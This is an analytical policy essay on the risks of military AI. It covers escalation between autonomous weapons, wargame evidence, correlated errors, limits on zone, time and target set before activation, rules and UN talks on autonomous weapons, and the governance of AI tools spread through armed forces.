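Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret, because an enemy could learn from it which sites they watch and how quickly they act. That justifies withholding details of individual targets during a war, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold totals from lawmakers with security clearances or to refuse to publish them a year later. In the Minab case, where the target is already public, the most useful facts would be the date of the newest image anyone opened before approving the school as a target, and the reason someone gave for overriding the warning.

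## Whether keeping AI at the tactical level contains the risk

One possible response to mistakes like the one at Minab is to keep AI out of headquarters and allow it only in small units and weapons. The argument is that each tactical decision concerns one vehicle or drone, so a mistake does limited, local harm, and senior officers can correct its cause before it does more damage. On this view, AI is safer at the tactical level than at headquarters, where one bad output can misdirect a campaign.

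Automatic missile defence is the best evidence for this view. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, points out that armed forces have used semi-autonomous systems such as Aegis and Patriot for decades, and that weapons in the air and at sea mostly attack aircraft and ships, not individual people. A captain with seconds to stop a missile may have no better option than an automatic system. These defences have shot down friendly aircraft, but none of their mistakes has started a war.

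Uncrewed systems may also lower the stakes of a clash. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, which crashed in the Black Sea. Nobody died, and the two countries did not start fighting. CNAS describes uncrewed systems as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because a state can lose one without having to avenge a crew. However, commanders may take more risks with them. If each incident were a fifth as likely to escalate but incidents became ten times as common, the total risk of escalation would double.

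The task explains missile defence's record more than the level of command does. Missile defence systems target a narrow class of fast objects, often with few civilians nearby. A national air-defence centre that fired automatically at the same missiles would have most of these advantages, while a drone that searches a town for vehicles has almost none of them, even if a junior soldier launches it.

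### Johnson's objection

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that limiting automation to the tactical level will do little to contain its strategic effects. One reason is that information passes up the chain of command. If software in a forward unit mistakes a supply convoy for an armoured column, the error may reach a general as a report that the enemy is advancing. The general then bases a strategic decision on the software's error, even though no AI is used to make that decision.

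Johnson also expects the boundary between machine prediction and human judgement to blur. Armed forces could try to preserve that boundary through training and wargames, but tired people defer to software, and governments fear that a rival will automate first. Junior leaders under pressure might ignore the software's recommendations, change its settings without permission or retaliate in ways that contradict their government's aims. In the 1990s the US general Charles Krulak called such leaders "strategic corporals" because their decisions could have strategic consequences despite their low rank.

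Small decisions have sometimes had large consequences, such as the decision aboard USS Vincennes to fire on an airliner. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, bad weather and false radar returns helped convince Americans that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked, although the attack appears to have been imaginary. CNAS treats this as perhaps the best example of partly inadvertent escalation, since the United States then entered direct war with North Vietnam. It adds that the defence secretary appears to have misled Congress to deepen American involvement. The escalation therefore depended on leaders' choices as well as the radar error.

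People made these mistakes without modern AI, which is a problem for Johnson's argument. If every tactical decision can have strategic effects, the worry applies to soldiers as well as software. Johnson needs to show that AI makes such effects more frequent, faster or harder to stop, but offers mostly theory on this point. "Do little" is also too strong. Keeping AI out of a cabinet's deliberations would still prevent a faulty forecast from reaching ministers directly, although it would not stop a weapon at sea from killing another country's sailors.

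### When opposing systems react to each other

Senior leaders can correct a tactical mistake only if they have time to intervene. Suppose two opposing patrols each have software that returns fire without waiting for approval. Blue's software fires two shots for every one it receives, while Red's fires 0.8 on average. Red's officers could fairly call their setting restrained, because it fires less than it receives. Yet each full round multiplies the shooting by 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. Ten shots from Red would grow to about 105 after five rounds, which would take less than a minute at ten seconds a round.

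If Red answered with 0.4 shots instead, each round would multiply the shooting by 0.8 and the exchange would die out. Whether the shooting escalates depends on both sides' settings, but each side knows only its own, so neither can rule out escalation by testing its own system. Real patrols would run out of ammunition or targets, which limits the shooting, but dozens of people might be dead by then.

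This can happen without any software malfunctioning. CNAS distinguishes accidental escalation, which starts with an unplanned incident, from inadvertent escalation, in which a planned action has consequences that nobody anticipated. The patrols are an example of the second, since both systems did what their owners wanted. A low error rate is therefore reassuring about misidentified targets, but is little help in predicting how two correctly working systems will affect each other.

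When the shooting stops, leaders on each side have to decide whether the other side meant to fire. According to CNAS, outsiders cannot readily verify whether a machine was under remote control or which rules its owner had programmed for emergencies. A claim that the machine malfunctioned may be true and still sound like an excuse. CNAS also found in 2024 that the United States and China were not using crisis links between their militaries in the way the United States and the Soviet Union had.

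Waiting for an explanation is especially dangerous at sea. A fleet that lands the first effective missile salvo can destroy much of its opponent's strength in minutes, so a smaller navy may become the larger one. A commander who thinks a second attack is coming has a reason to fire before the facts are clear. However, CNAS notes that few major wars have begun with an accidental clash, and that Chinese doctrine strongly values keeping control during a crisis. Both governments would have strong reasons to stop, but they might not have time to do so.

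### What the 2010 flash crash shows

People who worry about such exchanges often compare them to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US share indexes, already down more than 4 percent that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. US regulators traced the plunge partly to one large automated sale of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at an agreed price. At one point, high-speed traders' programs traded more than 27,000 of these contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with each other. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall.

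The comparison supports the modest claim that programs which each follow sensible rules can together produce an unwanted result before people understand what is happening. It also suggests that a short pause can break the cycle.

The flash crash does not show that a "flash war" is likely. Programs can trade thousands of contracts in seconds, while missiles need minutes to fly and ships carry a limited number of them. These physical limits make runaway escalation harder to start, but it would also be harder to stop or undo. A financial exchange can suspend trading for everybody at once, and after the crash the authorities cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No neutral body can pause two navies, and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed.

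CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that researchers had supported claims about flash wars with literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games, but had not tested them. It adds that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This is a fair point about systems that forecast an opponent's intentions, but it is much less relevant to a weapon that returns fire, because the weapon can help start a war without predicting one.

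### What wargames have found

The most direct evidence for fast escalation comes from a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2020. The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, so a seemingly technical setting on a ship can become a threat from one government to another. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. RAND calls the work exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how often it would happen.

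*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game, in which 214 people with national-security backgrounds played in 48 teams. They acted as senior officials advising the American president while Chinese militia boats harassed a US carrier group near Taiwan. The carrier group had a new AI system that linked the defences of all its ships and could fire with or without human approval. Running it fully autonomously would make the group 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat, but only the president could authorise its use.

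Some teams learned that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others that it was correct 95 to 99 percent of the time. The designers also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither difference had a significant effect on the teams' choices. The weaker system would make 15 to 30 mistakes in 100 assessments and the better one would make one to five, so teams would ideally be more cautious with the weaker one. However, with roughly 24 teams for each level of accuracy, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

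In the second half, the president had switched on the system regardless of the team's advice, and a destroyer fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese crew members. Players learned that the system had not performed as intended. In China the dead became heroes, and people on social media demanded punishment. The teams then responded differently depending on whether Beijing moved to take control of the seas around Taiwan or called for calm.

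The designers scripted the accident for every team, so the game cannot show how likely one is, and its results cannot be compared with a crisis in which the system worked. Lamparth and colleagues report that teams that were aggressive in the first half had a 94 percent chance of being aggressive in the second, compared with 65 percent for teams that had been conciliatory. But their list of aggressive actions includes defending and deterring, so these percentages overstate how warlike the players were. The scenario is most useful as a warning that a defence with a good record against missiles becomes much more dangerous when it is also used to assess small boats with people on board.

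The best evidence against a general link between AI and escalation comes from two exercises that CSIS ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a fictional nuclear-armed state, Green, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was threatening Green's ally. Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent over three rounds. Only one randomly chosen group of players knew how far Purple had adopted AI.

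The two groups did not differ significantly in their early strategy, their choice of targets within Purple's military network, or their estimates of how likely nuclear escalation was. But after Purple launched widespread conventional strikes, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited responses, while those who did not know chose more forceful ones, though still without nuclear weapons.

Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the exercises tested the effect of uncertainty about AI rather than of AI itself. They also included no machine that fired faster than the players could think. The results are therefore compatible with RAND's. Experienced people may handle an AI-equipped rival calmly when they have time to deliberate, but lose control when machines act between their meetings. Games played by language models are unlikely to settle the matter, because their results vary with the set-up.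 League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation based on earlier studies, but the game they ran in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* stopped short of war.

### Ten errors or a hundred

The claim that errors stay local also depends on whether the machines make their mistakes independently. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 engagements a day with software that is wrong 1 percent of the time. It should expect ten errors a day on average, whether one central model or a thousand onboard copies make the decisions. What changes is how far a particular day can be from that average. Statisticians measure this with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average:

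Standard deviation = √[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)]

Here n is the number of engagements, p is the error rate and r is the correlation between the errors in any two engagements. If r is 0, an error in one engagement does not change the chance of an error in the other. If r is 1, the two errors always occur together.

| | Independent errors (r = 0) | Shared errors (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
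| Expected errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 32 |
| Example of a daily pattern | Usually between 4 and 16 | None on ten days, about 110 on the eleventh |

A correlation of 0.1 has a large effect because 1,000 engagements contain almost 500,000 pairs, and a slight tendency to fail together adds up across all of them. The number of errors cannot fall below zero, so the larger spread must come from occasional days with many errors. In the table's example, the software makes no mistakes for ten days, then on the eleventh encounters a new kind of camouflage and gets 11 percent of that day's engagements wrong.

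Identical software is the obvious source of such a correlation. If a thousand drones carry the same model and one mistakes a tractor for a launcher, the rest probably will too. The Belfer Center at Harvard points out that fully autonomous weapons cut off from their operators would also have to apply the law of armed conflict themselves, using whatever interpretation the Pentagon had built into them. A mistake in that interpretation would affect every weapon running the software, rather than the single unit affected when a human officer misreads a rule.

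A day with 110 errors can be worse than eleven days with ten each, even though the total is the same. An enemy might dismiss ten scattered strikes on the wrong vehicles as the usual confusion of war but take 110 on one morning for a deliberate offensive. Investigators who can examine 20 incidents a day would need most of a week to examine all 110. Testing is also less informative when errors are concentrated. In the example, a ten-day trial has about a 39 percent chance of recording no errors, and the force might then field the software with great confidence.

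Shared errors do have the advantage of being easier to notice than unrelated ones, which may never form a pattern. A hundred identical mistakes point to a common cause, and one update may fix it everywhere. Using several different models would reduce the correlation, but the force would have to test each one, and some would be less accurate. If variety raised the error rate to 2 percent, the average would double to 20 errors a day, with a standard deviation of about 4 if the errors were independent. That is plainly worse if each error is a strike that kills a family, but it could be better if the main fear is that many errors on one day would start a war.

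### The risks of a single central system

A single central system can fail for every unit at once. If 50 units rely on a central service that is down 1 percent of the time, they lose about 50 unit-days of service over 100 days, all on the same day. If each unit instead ran its own system that was down 3 percent of the time, the force would lose about 150 unit-days, but usually only one or two units would be down at a time. The central service is down for a third as much time but is more likely to leave all 50 units without service at once, and an enemy who can cause the outage will choose when it happens.

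Intrusion can be worse than an outage, because a unit notices a blank screen but may not notice that someone has moved a hospital's marker on the map. Project Ploughshares warns that highly networked command systems are exposed to cyber intrusion, false signals and manipulated data. Johnson recounts that in 2009 Shiite militia fighters used ordinary commercial software to access unprotected video from American Predator drones. Watching the video was far less serious than changing what the Americans saw would have been. Minab suggests that a false entry could travel far even without an intruder.

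Central systems are easier to guard and correct, because specialists can watch one place and repair it for everyone. Johnson uses the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why neither centralised nor distributed AI is clearly safer. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee, so people on the spot need the freedom to improvise. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack, so someone at the centre needs the power to stop everything quickly. A force with many fast, connected AI systems needs both local freedom and central control, and more of one usually means less of the other.

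Spreading AI across many machines removes the single point of failure only if the machines do not share some other dependency. A thousand drones may fly without a link to headquarters and still receive their software from the same server every week. An intruder who altered one update could affect all of them. The automatic defence in Lamparth's game had a similar weakness on a smaller scale. It was a tactical system, but it linked every ship in the carrier group, so a fault in how it assessed small boats could have appeared on all of them at once.

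## Setting limits in advance instead of approving each action

When there is too little time for a person to approve each action, the main solution is to set limits before the system is activated. A commander can then spend a week deciding what the defences may shoot at, instead of leaving an operator to judge a drone in eight seconds, which is too short to check much. People set limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and usually specify conditions under which the system must stop. The system then acts within those limits without further approval.

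Governments have broadly accepted the idea of setting limits in advance for some years. In 2023 the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems concluded that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's later draft, *Rolling text* (2025), lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

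### A base that may shoot down only drones

Suppose a system that defends an air base may engage only uncrewed aircraft, inside a set zone, for a set period. The settings in the table are illustrative.

| Limit | Setting at the base | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Uncrewed aircraft only | Shooting down a helicopter |
| Area | Above the base and up to one kilometre beyond the fence | Shooting at a drone over the nearby town |
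| Duration | 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Leaving the system on when morning flights begin |
| Number of engagements | Ten, after which the operator has to renew permission | A long run of identical mistakes |
| Conditions for stopping | The operator's order, or notice of a friendly flight | Carrying on after the situation has changed |

Limits can greatly reduce mistakes without improving the software. Suppose 40 harmless aircraft a day come close enough for the system to engage, and it would mistake 2 percent of them for attackers. Running all day without limits, it would make 0.8 mistakes a day, or about one every 30 hours. If it may engage only inside a set zone at night, and only five of the 40 enter that zone, one of them at night, the figure falls to 0.02, or one mistake every 50 nights. The base would then need another defence in the daytime.

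A machine can apply some of these limits more reliably than others. It can enforce the duration with a clock, the zone with a map and the number of engagements with a counter. The rule about uncrewed aircraft depends on the recognition software, which is the part most likely to be wrong. If the software mistakes a small helicopter for a drone, the system will fire at the helicopter while appearing to obey the rule. A commander who doubts the software should therefore tighten the limits on zone and duration first.

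The cap of ten also gives the operator a useful task, and a more realistic one than making ten separate judgements in eight seconds each. If drones arrive every six seconds, the system reaches its cap in just under a minute. During that minute the operator can ask whether the whole picture looks like an attack, and then make one decision about the next ten engagements. But the operator has to renew permission before the eleventh drone gets through, so a cap that is too low again leaves too little time to judge.

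Changing a setting can also change how law or policy classifies a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit several official American definitions, depending on their operating mode, and gives the example of a defence against rockets, artillery and mortar shells. A rule on "autonomous weapons" may therefore cover the base's system at night but not during the day, when a person approves each shot.

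### The case for judgement at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-moment human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest, because combat leaves people little time and poor information. He says human judgement should count most when designers and commanders build the system and set its parameters.

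Santoro gives the example of a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. Soldiers know little else about it, so they judge it by how it moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Defenders of human control say that nobody can write such judgement down. Santoro replies that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model could in principle use them too, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

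Any rule for the van also has to balance the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of attacking a harmless vehicle. Santoro considers this balance a matter for doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability, and thinks a frightened soldier should not have to settle it alone. If a commander decides in advance that a wrongful attack is four times as bad as a missed threat, firing makes sense only when the probability of a threat is above 80 percent. A soldier who weighed the two errors equally would fire at anything above 50 percent, so without a common rule, whether the driver was attacked could depend on which soldier was on duty.

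Under this proposal, operators watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of its engagements, and intervene when they find one. They do not second-guess individual decisions.

Santoro's argument is convincing for the base at night but weaker elsewhere, because it assumes an operator under extreme time pressure "with no more information than the system itself possesses". The targeting officer who opens the video and sees a seed drill has more information than the map symbol conveys, and ten minutes to use it. Most strikes on buildings are more like the officer's case.

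Watching for system-wide failure is also slow, because failures show up only after several mistakes. Suppose the base's system is normally wrong in 2 percent of its engagements, and a new model of farm drone raises this to 10 percent. There is still a 35 percent chance that the next ten engagements include no mistakes. After 50 engagements the operator could expect about five mistakes instead of one, which is easier to notice, provided that somebody finds the wreckage and reports what it was. Discovering a fault this way is acceptable if the mistakes destroy a few farm drones, but not if they mean bombing five wrong houses.

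### What people cannot settle beforehand

The most serious objection to advance limits is that circumstances change after activation. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) states that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time or place of the attack. The user approves a general description, and something that later fits it may no longer be what the user had in mind.

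Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. American policy treats "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group but does not specify how narrowly people must define such a group.

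According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the UN expert group distinguished a "specific group of targets", which the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, from a category within which the system picks its own targets. On that reading, the swarm has an approved target as long as it follows the formation, but it selects its own targets if it attacks any tank it finds nearby.

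The reply to this objection is to keep the period short and the area small. If there is a 1 percent chance each minute that something happens which would make the attack wrong, such as civilians reaching the target, the chance that it has happened is about 18 percent after 20 minutes and 70 percent after two hours. A two-hour permission may be reasonable over open sea, where the chance per minute is tiny, but reckless on a road full of refugees.

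Limiting the types of target also helps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to ordinary use before a weapon strikes it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank remains a military object while the drone is in the air, but its crew may surrender, and a target list cannot account for that.

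Critics also object that designers cannot foresee every situation. Santoro replies that people struggle with novelty too, and that a single tired operator is unlikely to do better in a situation for which extensive operational data has not prepared a model. This is a good answer when somebody has to act at once, but otherwise a puzzled person can often hold fire, whereas a model may confidently label something it has never encountered. Careful design also does not resolve Payne's worry that commanders often discover what they want only as events unfold, because designers cannot encode priorities that a commander does not yet have. Limits on area and time are a partial remedy, since they work even when no person or machine recognises that the situation is new.

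The third difficulty is responsibility. If a commander decides to bomb a building that turns out to be a school, investigators know whom to question, but if a system chose the building, they may have to consider the engineer who designed the algorithm, the official who bought it and the leader who authorised its use. Santoro thinks existing military justice can cope, because it already distinguishes between mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed the testing rules would be judged differently from one who ignored a known fault.

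That deals well with a single careless person, but less well with a chain of people who each made a small, defensible choice, as may have happened with the old database entry at Minab. Just Security notes that it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original attack on the tanks could be held legally responsible for what the swarm did afterwards. A force can reduce this uncertainty by making one named officer accept each set of limits in writing, including when they expire. The officer would then be accountable for allowing the drone two hours on a crowded road, even if nobody could have predicted which vehicle it would hit.

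### Nuclear authority in the Cold War

Political leaders faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons long before AI. In the 1950s American officials feared that a Soviet attack would kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order a response. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised in advance the use of nuclear weapons for air defence against bombers, which commanders would have had little time to stop. He approved a wider authorisation in 1957, and a small number of senior commanders had received detailed instructions by the end of 1959. The instructions, since declassified, allowed them to act in defined emergencies when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide.

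In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a major Soviet attack and could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own. Kennedy left commanders' delegated authority in place, but in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, so that troops who held a weapon could not use it without a code from higher command. Rules requiring at least two people to handle a weapon or carry out a launch guarded against a single rogue or mistaken officer. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson's administration narrowed the instructions so that commanders would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

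The same fear led the Soviet Union to build a system called Perimeter in the 1980s. According to former Soviet officials, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker, who would make the final decision.

These arrangements resemble advance limits in that leaders set conditions early because they might be unable to decide later. The main difference is that the authority went to people. An American general with Eisenhower's instructions could still decline to act on a confused report for a reason nobody had written down, which the base's air-defence system cannot do. But the general's mistake could have killed millions, while the system's would probably destroy one aircraft, so the system can be tolerable with less discretion.

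The coded locks are the most useful precedent. Before them, little except orders, guards and discipline stopped a unit from using its weapons. A limit that exists only in the base's operating manual is equally weak, because a tired crew can forget to switch the system off at 4 a.m. A timer that switches it off automatically is much better. But the locks prevent only unauthorised use, so a commander with a valid code and a false report of an attack could still have fired. No commander ever used the delegated authority, so there is also no operational record to learn from.

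### What the rules require

None of the main American or international rules and proposals on autonomous weapons demands that a person approve every engagement.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Approval of every engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Policy in force, with an update due since September 2026 | No |
| US Senate defence bill | Committee draft of June 2026 | No, but AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
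| ICRC proposals | Proposed for a treaty | No for objects such as tanks; a ban on autonomous attacks on people |
| UN experts' elements | Agreed in September 2026, not binding | No |

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats called it deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A week of planning could therefore be enough at the air base, while a strike on a building might require a person to examine the target.

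Lawfare explains that the directive only determines which weapons need additional review, though many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it bans some. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The 2023 version exempts operator-supervised systems that protect an occupied base from sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects such as drones and missiles and not at people. Our base could probably use this exemption. The directive also effectively sets a limit in advance, because it expects a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator before continuing.

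The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Modifying an approved missile defence to attack small crewed boats would almost certainly require a new review. It is harder to judge when software that changes every few days has become substantially different. If each update is small, none may trigger a review, even if the model after 50 updates is very different from the one officials approved.

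The requirements described here are those of the January 2023 version. The update that President Trump ordered in June could change them. The White House wanted the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The September deadline has passed, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it.

Congress may put some of these limits into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation. Systems would need fail-safes for manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would track failures, unintended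 behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

These requirements suit the base well because the operator sits beside the system. They are harder to apply to a drone that has lost its link. Whether such a drone complies would depend largely on whether a built-in timer counts as a way to end its operation. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, so the Pentagon would keep much of its discretion. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would have to test whether these weapons work against an adaptive enemy faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

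The bill is much stricter on nuclear weapons and would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to start a launch or detonation. It would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The bill was still a committee draft, not yet binding on the Pentagon, when Arms Control Today described it in July.

The ICRC proposes the clearest limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. Within limits on its use, a weapon could still choose its own targets among objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, without a person approving each shot. In attacks aimed at people, a person would have to select the target, which is nearly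 the same as requiring approval of each shot. The base could therefore keep its defence against drones, but could not let it fire on its own at intruders climbing the fence.

The UN talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 states have joined. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The expert group spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The agreed elements require enough control and human judgment to comply with international law.

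Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked delegates whether human control could come before the weapon chooses a target, and they had discussed this openly. They did not all interpret the agreed text in the same way. Turkey said that it should not be understood to require constant direct human control, and that a weapon could act autonomously within parameters a person had authorised earlier. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had brought late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

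Some of the disputed details are important for advance limits. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates in September to retain assurances that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters, and that people can deactivate it. Without the first assurance, a weapon could widen its own zone, making the week of planning largely useless. In August, the ICRC objected that the group had dropped an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature.

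The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

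The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty. The existing law of armed conflict applies to every attack, but until states agree on something firmer, each government decides how small the zone, how short the period and how narrow the list of targets must be.

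## Governing AI that is spread through an armed force

Limits such as the air base's zone and timer suit only the software they were set for. At a single base, an officer can easily check that the software hasn't changed. An army with hundreds of units, each using several AI tools that change every few weeks, may not know which versions it is running, and a general who wants to withdraw a faulty version first has to find out which units are using it.

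### How leaders lose track of AI

AI often enters an armed force without anyone in charge deciding to adopt it. A supplier adds a summarising feature to software that a logistics office already uses, or a lieutenant builds an agent on a central platform. Users of one such platform, GenAI.mil, had built hundreds of thousands of agents by June. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, excludes common office tools when the material they produce carries little risk. That is sensible for meeting minutes. If an intelligence officer starts using the same tool to condense twenty reports on a building into one paragraph, the risk is no longer low and the directive should apply, but perhaps only that officer knows the tool is being used this way.

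Units also change the software they receive, or fail to install what headquarters sends. Suppose headquarters sends ten separate patches to 200 units in a year, and each unit has a 10 percent chance of missing each one. Only about 70 units will have all ten. The other 130 could be running any of 1,023 other combinations, and testing the complete version does not reliably show how those will behave.

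The combined effect of many small recommendations is even harder to see. In a hypothetical case, route-planning software compares two roads every morning and recommends the slightly safer one to 40 patrol leaders, who reasonably accept. After a month, no patrol has used the eastern road, and the villagers along it conclude that the army has abandoned them. No commander decided to abandon them, and a check of any single recommendation would have found nothing wrong. To see the pattern, someone at brigade level would have to look at the whole month's recommendations together.

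### Knowing what is in use and who is responsible

A force can start with a register in which each unit records its AI systems, their versions and purposes, and when they were last tested. A central office keeps the combined list. The United States has something similar for drones. The Blue List is the Pentagon's inventory of approved drone systems, parts and software, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launches directive to establish U.S. drone superiority*. A list of approved products helps a unit decide what to buy, but an officer who has to withdraw a bad version needs to know which machines are running it.

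Registers also go out of date. If software changes weekly and a clerk updates the register monthly, the entry will be wrong about three-quarters of the time. Systems that report their version whenever they have a connection would help. Units may also leave a tool off the register for fear of losing it, so a central office that approves useful tools quickly will probably have a more accurate register.

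Every system on the register needs a named owner. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), this person is the Accountable Officer. The department requires a record whenever accountability passes to someone else, for example when a system moves from acquisition into service. An officer who delegates authority remains accountable. Britain assigns the role by organisation, so the Army, the Royal Navy and other organisations each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that competent people hold clear responsibilities at lower levels.

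Naming an officer as the owner of an AI system may achieve very little. One senior officer cannot know which systems every platoon is using, and a captain who owns a system but has no power to switch it off mainly takes the blame when it fails. Officers also change jobs often, and if one owner learns that the software confuses tractors with launchers but doesn't write this down, the next will have to discover it again. Australia tries to prevent this by requiring officers to document a system's risks and limitations and pass that information on before the handover.

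Owners at lower levels also need written limits on what they may decide. A battalion might be free to switch a tool off but have to ask its brigade before adding a type of target. In Britain, the level of approval depends on the risk. Critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to a minister, while the organisation that runs the project can approve moderate and minor ones itself. The rating counts only the risk that remains if the safeguards are "working as intended", which gives a project team a reason to be optimistic about them. A team that assumes its reviewers catch nearly every error may need a lower level of approval than a team that has measured how many they miss.

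### Testing and updating

Developers cannot test a system everywhere that troops might use it. JSP 936 requires teams to define the conditions in which they have shown that a system works, and to monitor whether it is still operating within them. If the test environment differs from the final one, they have to analyse the differences. A unit could also test the software itself on pictures from its sector. It would need somebody who knows what each picture shows, and enough pictures, because small samples can mislead. If the software gets 5 percent of local vehicles wrong, the unit would need 59 pictures for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake.

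A model updated to recognise new camouflage may get worse at something it used to do well, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, so earlier test results may no longer hold. The British directive therefore requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. A central office can also release the update to a few units first and keep the previous version ready. If these precautions take weeks, units will probably patch the software themselves, as Ukrainian soldiers did when Russian camouflage confused their drones.

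### Reporting and stopping faults

When a fault gets through anyway, investigators need records to trace it. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) recommends that AI systems generate detailed audit trails and that operations rooms keep a logbook of every order about their use. The logbook is especially useful when a drone loses its link and then explodes, because the unit that launched it still has the version number, the limits and the order. A drone that returns can store its own record and send it later. But a battalion whose drones produce 10,000 entries a day will probably read them only after an accident, unless software picks out the unusual ones.

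Soldiers may notice a fault in an AI system long before anyone reviews its logs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which describes the first year of work under JSP 936, recommends AI officers in individual units who report incidents, much as existing safety programmes report mishaps. Reports can still be lost on their way up the chain of command. If each of four levels passes on 70 percent of the reports it receives, only 24 percent reach the top. A fault that ten units report separately then has about a 94 percent chance of reaching the top at least once, but a fault that only one unit reports probably won't. Sending a copy of every report straight to the central office would avoid this loss, but it would not help if soldiers stopped writing reports because commanders treated each one as an admission of failure.

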